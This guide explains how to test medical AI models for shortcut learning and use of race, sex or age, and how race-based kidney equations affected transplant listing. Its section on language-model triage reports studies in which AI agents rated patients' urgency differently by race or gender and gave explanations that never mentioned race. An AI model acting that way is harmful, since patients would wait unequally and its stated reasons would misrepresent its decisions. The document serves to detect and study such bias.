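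Good performance at a new hospital does not prove that a network relies on signs of disease, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. DeGrave's team found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals that had contributed no training data. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network that detects sex will keep part of its performance. The team concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of its network's performance, even though half of that performance remained at a new hospital.

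Average accuracy at the new hospital can also hide the failure. The invented numbers below show how models can rely on spurious correlations even when those with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data. Researchers have often found this pattern, and some took it to mean that spurious correlations are rare in practice.

| Model | Familiar hospital | New hospital, all images | 60% of the new images | Remaining 40% |
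|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 75% | 62.5% |
| B | 85% | 72% | 73% | 70.5% |
| C | 90% | 74% | 71% | 78.5% |

Model C looks best at both hospitals, yet it is the worst of the three for most of the new images.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups of images. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different source than the training data. The MIT team trained 1,800 networks on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. They then recorded which of 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, each network classified correctly.

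OODSelect gives every new image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make this quantity as small as possible:

correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

S is the number of images the analyst wants to select, and λ controls how strictly the method keeps to that number. The correlation is across networks, so a negative value means networks with higher accuracy on familiar X-rays tend to have lower accuracy on the selected ones.

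The correlation was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 of them, about 77%. Because a method that searches for a bad result will tend to find one, the team calculated the correlation on networks that had not been used to select the images. The finding also held when these networks had a different type of architecture from those used for selection, although the strength of the correlation changed. The correlation remained strongly positive on random selections of images and was near zero on selections of the most frequently misclassified images, so OODSelect had not simply picked out difficult X-rays.

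The selected X-rays differed somewhat from the rest. For instance, 68% of them showed a category of abnormalities in the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole collection. The proportions by sex and race also differed. These differences are only clues, and the team could not say which feature misled the networks.

In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75 percent comes from the chest X-rays and the 6 percent from a collection of drawings and photographs. In a set of tissue slides from a new hospital, the share was about 40 percent. The correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across 1,800 networks, so "worst" is a strong word for it. It doesn't show how any one network will perform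 or how much accuracy the patients lose. In the invented table, model C is only four points behind model A on the larger group.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general-purpose vision-language models without training them on the task. The models' correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94, but the team warns against interpreting this as robustness. The models may have seen these public images during training, or all the collections may have been equally unfamiliar to them.

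Few hospitals could train 1,800 networks to run OODSelect, but the team has published the selections for the collections it studied. A hospital choosing between a few models can compare them within subgroups of its own patients before picking the one with the best average performance.

### Cover or edit part of the image

Masking parts of an image is the most direct way to find out which parts a network uses, which none of these tests shows. If a network meant to detect lung disease scores almost as well with the lungs covered, it must be getting its information elsewhere. In 2020, Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs. Networks trained on what remained performed about as well as published COVID-19 detectors.

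The reverse test, which keeps only the lungs, is less conclusive because the scanner's sharpness and contrast affect the lung pixels too. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux, who isolated the lungs before classifying the images and still found signs of bias in the dataset. The outline of the lungs can also reveal the patient's position or sex. Masking can also exaggerate a problem, since a network may do badly on partly black images simply because it wasn't trained on any.

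Changing one small feature avoids most of these difficulties. The letter that marks the patient's left or right side differed in style between DeGrave's two sources. The team swapped these markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without COVID-19 and fell about 280-fold for the patient with it. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

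This is strong evidence that the network used these features, at least in the images tested. An analyst could use the same approach to settle the question about chest drains, by erasing the drain and leaving the lung unchanged. However, the approach can only test features that someone already suspects.

### Heat maps can suggest a feature but not confirm it

A *heat map*, or saliency map, colours each pixel according to its influence on the prediction. DeGrave's team used a method called expected gradients, which starts from a reference image, such as another patient's X-ray, and gradually blends it into the X-ray being explained. At each step, it measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the prediction. It then adds up these effects and averages them over many reference images. The maps often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which gave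 the team ideas about what to edit.

Heat maps mislead most easily when they look reassuring. A bright patch over the lungs shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network detects in them, which could be diseased tissue or a scanner's contrast setting. In Bassi and Attux's study, the maps highlighted areas that radiologists also consider important, even though the data were biased. Shortcuts that affect the whole image may not produce a patch. Zech's team divided each X-ray into 49 squares and found that many of them helped a network recognise the hospital.

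Some heat maps depend little on the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, and several methods still produced similar maps because they mostly traced the edges in the image. An analyst can repeat this check in minutes and should not defend a model with a method that fails it.

DeGrave's team also looked for changes to an X-ray that would change the classifier's prediction. They trained a *generative adversarial network*, which learns to produce realistic images, to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 source, and vice versa. The network altered the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the side markers and the image borders. The original classifier usually assigned the altered images to the new class. This method can reveal features that a heat map misses, but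 it alters many features at once, so it doesn't show how much each one matters.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should require such explanations before they use a model. But their most convincing evidence came from the marker swap, which tested what the heat maps had suggested. If hospitals required only heat maps, a bad model could look trustworthy.

### Audit the dataset before training

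Most of these tests need a finished model, but an audit of the dataset can find likely shortcuts earlier, when it is still possible to collect different images.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have developed an audit called G-AUDIT. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues described it in an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), and ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its journal publication in July. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, the audit estimates its *utility*, which is how much it reveals about the label, and its *detectability*, which is how well a model can work it out from the image. A network can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is both related to the disease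 and detectable in the image.

The team applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the label recording whether each lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
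| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the dimensions of the image carry the highest risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The team resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but a model could still predict the original size.

To express the risk in terms of AUC, the team added an artificial attribute to the data, varied its utility and measured how much a model's AUC fell when the attribute stopped being informative. The results suggested that AUC could fall by up to about 0.2 for the riskiest real attributes. That is a worst case, and a network trained on these photographs might rely on the year much less or not at all.

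The audit also works on text and patient records. In doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, the medical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex for two of the three types of language studied. But specialty can act as a proxy for sex or race, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in that dataset were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

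G-AUDIT cannot assess an attribute that nobody recorded, so it would miss an unlabelled chest drain. Other audits examine the images directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If one of them can distinguish positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, free software that checks large collections of X-rays and flags those a person should review.

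An audit that finds no problems rules out only the properties it tested, and only as shortcuts to the label. Skin colour had a utility of zero in the lesion photographs, so it did not help a model predict malignancy when used alone. A model could still miss more cancers on dark skin if it was trained on few examples of them, and the audit would not detect this.

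## Find out whether the model uses a protected characteristic

Leaving race, sex or age out of a model's inputs doesn't make its predictions independent of them. An analyst who suspects that a model depends on one of these characteristics has three questions to answer:

- *Is the information in the data?* If so, someone could work out the characteristic from the other inputs.
- *Does the model encode it?* If so, someone could work out the characteristic from the features that the model computes internally.
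- *Does the model use it?* If so, the predictions would change if the model lost the information.

A model can't use a characteristic that its data don't reveal, but it can encode one without using it.

### Race in X-rays and vital signs

Neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, although radiologists generally believe that nobody can. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. The AUCs were still 0.96 to 0.98 when the team tested each network on the other two collections. For chest CT scans the AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96, and for mammograms the AUC was 0.81.

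The networks worked on images from other hospitals, so they were probably not relying on one hospital's equipment. The team then tested other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Use the network only on X-rays with no abnormality | 0.94 |
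| Denser bones | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Breast density and age, in mammograms | Predict race from these two alone | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | Predict race from these alone | 0.65 |

No part of the image was essential, and the networks usually performed almost as well on one ninth of an X-ray. They also did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays.

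However, when the team trained a network on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC for predicting race was only 0.75. Some of the drop may come from a smaller training set, because balancing a dataset often means discarding images, but differences in disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

Later work partly explains how networks recognise race in chest x-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy, and found that the number of pixels of each shade carries information about race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the signal to how the images were taken. Some of what the networks detect may therefore be an artefact.

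Much of the information about race in vital signs comes from a measuring device. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used American intensive care records to match 844 Black patients with 844 white patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen with an AUC of 0.74.

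The most informative measurement was blood oxygen from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the finger. Skin colour affects its readings. The median reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for white patients, although measurements from a line in the artery were almost the same for both groups (97.6% and 97.4%). A model with the oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate had an AUC of 0.72. When the team replaced the oximeter readings with the arterial ones, the AUC fell to 0.60. Blood pressure was less informative, whether staff measured it with a cuff (AUC 0.64) or in the artery (AUC 0.63). Among patients with heart failure, none of the models did much better than guessing.

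Echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart, gave a different result. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on videos from Stanford and tested it at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Its AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race, depending on the racial group. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

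Duffy's team suspected that even this modest signal came from other differences between the groups. At Cedars-Sinai, for example, 58.5% of white patients were men, compared with 54.1% of Black patients. The team therefore built training sets with controlled imbalances between the sexes. When men made up half of both the white and the non-white patients, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose to about 0.85, the same as for recognising sex, as the team moved towards a set in which every white patient was male and every other patient was female. In that extreme case, "white" and "male" are the same label, so a network can score well by recognising sex alone. Imbalances in age had the same effect.

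This shows that an AUC for predicting race depends partly on the dataset, so an analyst should measure it on the patients in question and repeat the measurement within groups of the same age and sex. The X-ray result still holds, because age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race far less well than the X-ray networks did.

### What deleting the race column achieves

If a model takes race as an input, two patients with otherwise identical records can get different predictions because of their recorded race. Deleting the race column prevents this. For a simple risk score with a few predictors that carry little information about race, deleting the column may remove most of the predictions' dependence on race.

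Deleting the race column does not remove what the other inputs reveal about race. Chest X-rays reveal race almost completely, vital signs reveal it partly, and echocardiograms from a well-balanced dataset reveal very little about it. An analyst can check how much information remains by training a model to predict race from the other inputs. If the label itself is biased, deleting race may not help at all. The care-management software that Obermeyer's team studied did not take race as an input, yet it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

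When analysts retrain a model without the protected characteristic, the algorithm can shift weight onto proxies for it. For example, if race predicted the outcome and postcode predicts race, postcode may get a larger weight than before.

Developers should keep the protected characteristic in the dataset even if they remove it from the model's inputs. Gichoya and colleagues recommend recording self-reported race with medical images where possible, because nobody can check a model for racial differences without it.

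### Encoding without use

To measure encoding, an analyst freezes the trained network and records the numbers it computes just before its final answer. The analyst then trains a simple model, called a *probe*, to predict the characteristic from those numbers. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, on 480 chest X-rays, a probe recovered more demographic information than three experienced radiologists could see.

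A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The final answer is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. If sex affects only numbers with weights close to zero, a probe can detect sex easily, but sex has almost no effect on the answer.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both encoding and use on the same X-rays. They studied six foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Each model turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and the team trained simple classifiers on these lists to detect ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs. They then used a regression to estimate how much of each number a patient's characteristic could account for, subtracted that part and retrained the classifiers.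 If the classifiers had used the characteristic, their AUC should have fallen.

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the model | Average fall in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to detect in the models, but it mattered most, probably because it causes changes that overlap with the findings. Across 24 characteristics, the fall in AUC depended mainly on how strongly each was associated with the finding in the hospital's records.

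A model can also perform unequally across groups without using a protected characteristic. The AUCs of the best and worst of four racial groups differed by an average of 0.071, and removing race only reduced this to 0.070. Some of that gap is probably chance, because the groups' average AUCs across all the findings were similar, between 0.752 and 0.767.

The subtraction removes only linear information, which is what a weighted sum could pick up. A more flexible model could still predict sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91) from the remaining numbers. The results therefore apply to simple classifiers attached to a frozen network. Developers commonly train the whole network for the task, and it may then learn to use information about sex and race that it previously only encoded.

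*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a closer connection in networks trained in that way. Networks that encoded a characteristic more strongly also tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that recognised X-rays with no abnormality, 0.71 for race in those that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in those that detected a collapsed lung. However, the networks also differed in their training settings, which could have affected both the encoding and the gaps.

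Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to establish that a model uses information about protected characteristics. A more convincing test is to change the encoding deliberately.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed such a test. Their main example was a network that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and the characteristic was age. The test has five steps:

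1. *Choose a measure of unfairness.* The team looked separately at patients with and without the fluid, and fitted a curve to each group showing how the chance of a positive result changed with age. The unfairness score, s, is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring their direction. The odds of a positive result change by a factor of roughly e^(10s) for every ten years of age, so a score of 0 is ideal and a score of 0.02 means about 22% per decade.
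2. *Add a second task.* The network gets an extra output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
3. *Turn the encoding up or down.* During training, the team multiplied the corrections from the age task by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly. A negative one pushes it to discard information about age. With 25 factors and five random seeds for each, they trained 125 networks.
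4. *Measure the encoding.* They froze each network and trained a probe to predict age. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. Without any extra age task, the network for detecting fluid came out at about 11.9 years.
5. *See whether unfairness moves with the encoding.* If networks that encode age more strongly are consistently more unfair, age is acting as a shortcut. The team left out networks with an AUC below 0.8, because a network that detects nothing can look fair.

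Brown's team also altered the training data to check that the test worked. In the original X-rays, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. The team left out selected patients to widen this difference to 11 years in one dataset and nearly remove it in another. They then applied the test to race in a network that detects an enlarged heart, and to age in a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more unfairness.

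| Task | Characteristic | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, age difference widened | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, age difference removed | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The altered datasets also show that measuring how well a network encodes age isn't enough to tell whether it uses age. Among networks that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, average unfairness was 1.6% per decade for those trained on the data with no age difference and 47% for those trained on the data with the widened difference.

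The acne result shows why a shortcut shouldn't be blamed too quickly. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older people. But changing how it encoded age had no clear effect on the unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients, too few examples of them, or less accurate labels. If one of these is responsible, removing information about age won't help, but more photographs of older patients with acne might.

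However, the evidence that age played no part is not strong. The correlation for acne (0.18) was only slightly weaker than the one the team counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays (0.22), although only the X-ray correlation met the usual threshold for significance. The team concluded only that age did not appear to be the main cause.

Age can be a legitimate clue, since many lung and heart conditions become more common with age. Brown's team therefore counted an effect as a shortcut only if it increased unfairness without considerably improving the network's performance. In the dataset with the widened age difference, reducing the network's encoding of age roughly halved the unfairness and slightly lowered the AUC. In the tests on race and enlarged hearts, some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

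The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does. It also requires a record of the characteristic, enough patients in each group, and networks that vary widely in how strongly they encode the characteristic. Reducing the age information in a network may disturb other features that correlate with age, so differences between networks may not be due to age alone. A later section covers using the same technique to remove a correlation.

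### Brain scans and Alzheimer's disease

Another way to find out whether a network can use a characteristic is to train it on data in which the characteristic is correlated with the diagnosis, then test it on data in which that correlation is reversed. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* with brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition.

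They first showed that networks can recognise sex and race from the scans. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a group that the network finds with the share of its guesses of that group that are right. The scores were 0.87 to 0.93 for sex in the two collections with complete results. For race, they were at least 0.97 for white participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants, of whom there were far fewer.

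The team then built skewed training sets in which, for example, most of the people with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most of the healthy people were of the other. The test set had the opposite pattern. A network that had learned to recognise the disease should have done about as well as one trained on balanced data, but performance dropped markedly, as expected if the network relied on sex.

The team also used heat maps to rank the brain regions that influenced each network. The regions that gained influence after skewed training tended to be those that mattered for recognising sex, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 across two types of network and two skewed datasets.

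The evidence for race was weaker. The drop in performance was smaller, and the correlation between regions was 0.32 for one type of network and 0.08 for the other. The main collection included only 85 Black participants, so the team could not skew the training set as much as it had for sex. The team acknowledges that one network may have done badly on Black patients with Alzheimer's only because it was trained on so few.

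Achara's experiment shows that networks can use sex to diagnose Alzheimer's disease when sex predicts the diagnosis in the training data. A hospital's own model may have learned from much less skewed data, and shortcut testing is a more direct way to check whether it uses sex.

### Change one word in an otherwise identical case

Large language models take a patient's case as text input, so the analyst can use a simpler test: write two versions of the case that differ in a single demographic word, give both to the model and compare the answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a variant that adds one phrase, such as a note that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter, and leaves the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged. Any systematic difference between the answers must come from the added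 phrase.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, applied the test to teams of AI agents, which some developers hope will correct one another's mistakes. They took 120 real cases from a Boston emergency department and added "Black" or "White" to the patient's description, as in "A 47-year-old Black male presents". The models had to rate each case's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

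Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies answered independently, revised their answers twice after seeing those of their colleagues, and passed them to a final step that made the decision. Wang's team tried five models and four arrangements:

- every agent saw all the others' answers
- the agents formed a ring and saw their two neighbours' answers
- the agents formed a chain and saw only the previous agent's answer
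- one agent at the centre exchanged answers with the other four

They ran every combination three times, making 60 runs. In 57, the Black versions got more urgent levels on average than the white versions. In the other three there was no difference.

The differences were small, averaging between 0.019 and 0.069 of an urgency level for each combination. In one combination, the Black version got a more urgent level in 23 of 360 pairs and a less urgent level in 6. That is a net difference of 17 pairs out of 360, or an average gap of 0.047. For comparison, the models' urgency levels differed from those the hospital's staff assigned by about 0.7 to 1 level on average.

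The consistency is more impressive than the size, but the 60 runs are not independent because they all used the same 120 cases from one hospital, so a few unusual cases could have influenced many runs. The models were fairly small open ones from 2024 and 2025, and stronger current models may behave differently. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger study with similar results, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.

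In Wang's study, telling the final step to ignore race, or removing the race word from its input, changed the gap by only about 0.02 at most, because the earlier agents' urgency levels already reflected the word. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing the word from every agent's input closed the gap with almost no effect on accuracy but, like deleting the race column, this leaves any proxies in place.

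Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In a repeat of the experiment with two of the models, the agents had to give reasons. The two versions of a case ended with different urgency levels in 62 of 720 comparisons. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race, and each answer looked reasonable by itself.

### Separate a real effect from random variation

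A language model can give different answers to the same text, so some answers would change even if the patient's details did not. An analyst should run the unchanged case twice and count how often the answer differs. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) included this check in a test of five models on more than 9,000 emergency cases, each paired with a version in which the patient's gender and first name were changed. One model, Gemini-3-Flash, assigned a different urgency level in 11.7% of the pairs, compared with 0.4% when the text stayed the same.

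The direction of the changes matters as well as their frequency, because random changes should favour each group about equally often. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, the highest rate of the five models, but the changes almost balanced out. Its instability is still a reason not to use it for triage. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the female version got the less urgent level in 215 pairs for every 100 in which the male version did, so using it for triage would systematically make women wait longer.

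The swap should also change only one detail. Young and Matthews changed the name and gender together, then retested two of the models, changing only the gender. With DeepSeek, 157 pairs still disadvantaged the female version for every 100 that disadvantaged the male version. With Gemini, the imbalance disappeared, so it had depended on the name or on the combination of name and gender. Effects can also depend on two characteristics at once, so Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of sex and race in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*.

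### When the answer should change

A doctor should consider pregnancy when a 28-year-old woman has pain in the lower abdomen, but not when a 28-year-old man does. A model that recommends the same tests for both is wrong. If changing the patient's sex changes the model's answer, the model uses sex, as it should in this case.

Clinicians therefore need to decide what the ideal answers are before anyone runs the test. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), reviewers first judge whether the ideal answer should differ between the two versions, then whether the actual answers differ, and finally whether the pair shows bias. If the ideal answers are the same, a consistent difference between the actual answers is evidence of bias. If the ideal answers differ, reviewers have to compare each actual answer with the ideal one for that patient.

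Young and Matthews avoided the problem by leaving out obstetric cases and 22 others that could apply to only one sex. This makes the remaining comparisons easier to interpret, but the test can't show whether a model handles the excluded cases well.

The right answer is often uncertain. Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 hospitalised with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age. A model that predicts a higher risk for a young woman than for a young man may therefore be accurate. But the paper also cites evidence that women with heart attacks received less thorough investigation and treatment. Worse care could have caused some of the extra deaths, and the swap can't separate that from a biological difference.

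The test also does not show which of the two versions got the wrong answer, because each real patient has only one recorded outcome and the patient in the altered version never existed. In Wang's study, the models tended to rate cases as less urgent than the hospital's staff had. The more urgent levels for the Black versions were therefore, if anything, slightly closer to the staff's decisions, and the error may have been to underrate the urgency of the white versions. Wang and colleagues still consider the difference harmful, because emergency departments have limited capacity and patients with the same symptoms would wait for different lengths of time.

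An unchanged answer does not prove that the model is fair either. The swap leaves the rest of the case unchanged, including medicines, wording and other details that may act as proxies for the protected characteristic. A model could ignore the word "Black" and still do worse for Black patients because of how doctors wrote their notes. To detect this, an analyst has to compare the model's errors across groups of real patients.

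## Decide whether a protected characteristic may stay in the model

A test can show that a model uses race, sex or age, but not whether it should. The characteristic may make the predictions more accurate, including for patients in minority groups. Using it may also mean those patients receive less care, or lead doctors to mistake a social difference for a biological one. Most of the evidence concerns race in the United States, where doctors have long used formulas with an explicit term for race. These formulas are much simpler than a neural network, so the term's effect on each patient is easy to see.

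### For and against using race

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) makes the best-known case for removing race. It lists more than a dozen medical tools that adjust their output for the patient's race. One heart failure score added three points for any patient who was not Black, which made Black patients look less likely to die in hospital and so less in need of a specialist. A heart surgery calculator made Black patients look more likely to die, which could steer them away from surgery. Changing a low-risk bypass patient's race from white to Black raised the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%.

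Vyas and colleagues argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to a person's genes, since people differ more within racial groups than between them. Many racial differences in health probably come from the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. Adjusting for race does not address those causes and may make the differences seem natural. Racial categories also fit many people badly. For example, a birth calculator with one correction for Black patients and another for Hispanic patients doesn't indicate which to use for a Dominican woman who is both.

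Some adjustments are not even statistically sound. A score for kidney stones gave patients 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, but a later study at other hospitals found that race did not predict stones.

One argument for keeping race in the model is that it can improve decisions about individual patients' treatment. If Black patients have more heart attacks than white patients with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol, a model that omits race will underestimate Black patients' risk, and some of them will miss out on a drug that would have helped. This is true whatever causes the difference, even if race stands in for exposure to racism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when drugs were scarce, supporters summed up this position as "equal treatment for equal risk".

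Vyas and colleagues want researchers to keep recording race, and they would consider adjusting for it if the adjustment rested on robust evidence, had a plausible causal mechanism and reduced health inequities. They disagree with supporters of race-aware models mainly about whether a mechanism is necessary. Those supporters would use race without an explanation if it predicted reliably, because a forecast can be accurate even when nobody knows why a predictor works.

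### Kidney function and the transplant list

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. Measuring this directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate the rate from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Earlier studies had found higher creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured kidney function. The standard 2009 equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

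According to CU Anschutz, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn priority on the American transplant list only when their kidney function falls below 20. A patient with a reading of 18 qualifies. The old factor raised a Black patient's reading of 18 to 20.9, so that patient did not qualify until the unadjusted reading fell to about 17.3. If kidney function drops by 2 units a year, getting from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months.

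Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tested both deleting the race factor from an equation and fitting a new equation without race. They used data from 4,050 people whose kidney function researchers had measured directly. The table gives the median errors.

| Equation using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
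|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting the equation spread the error across both groups without narrowing the gap between them. The 2021 equation underestimates kidney function in Black participants by about as much as the old one overestimated it. An estimate that is too low puts a patient on the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys clear. For everyone else, the 2021 equation is less accurate than the old one and may delay a diagnosis.

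Adding a second blood test, for cystatin C, improves the estimates more than either change to the formula. Cystatin C is a protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker's team found that equations using both substances, without race, were more accurate than those using creatinine alone and had a smaller gap between the groups. In both groups, more than 90% of the estimates fell within 30% of the measured value. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review that pooled several studies, found that such equations had an average error of −1.8 for both Black and other participants. The figure for Black participants is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.1 to 2.6.

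American practice has moved towards the 2021 equation. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged doctors to use it for drug doses too, instead of a formula based on 249 white men. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the factor for Black patients and recommends more use of cystatin C.

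### Giving back lost waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant list, banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function, as Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. From January 2023, it also required transplant programmes to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race adjustment, and to credit them with the lost waiting time.

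Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results in 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay (2026) reported in March that 21,119 of them had been credited with a median of 1.7 years of extra waiting time. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then declined slowly, in parallel with the rate for other candidates. By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with restored time had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*.

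Kidneys are scarce, so the extra transplants for Black candidates might have meant fewer for others. About 31% of the candidates were Black, so if the supply of kidneys had stayed the same, the other candidates would have received about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings. The study found no significant change for them (a rise of 0.6), and the overall transplant rate was increasing at the time. This is reassuring, but a before-and-after comparison may not be able to detect a loss of about 2 per 1,000.

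The remedy did not reach many of the people it was meant for. In the first year, programmes adjusted only 32% of Black candidates' listings, CU Anschutz reports. Some patients had never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed. At one centre, described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of 274 eligible patients lacked the necessary laboratory records. Patients who had had the poorest access to care were therefore probably the least likely to regain waiting time.

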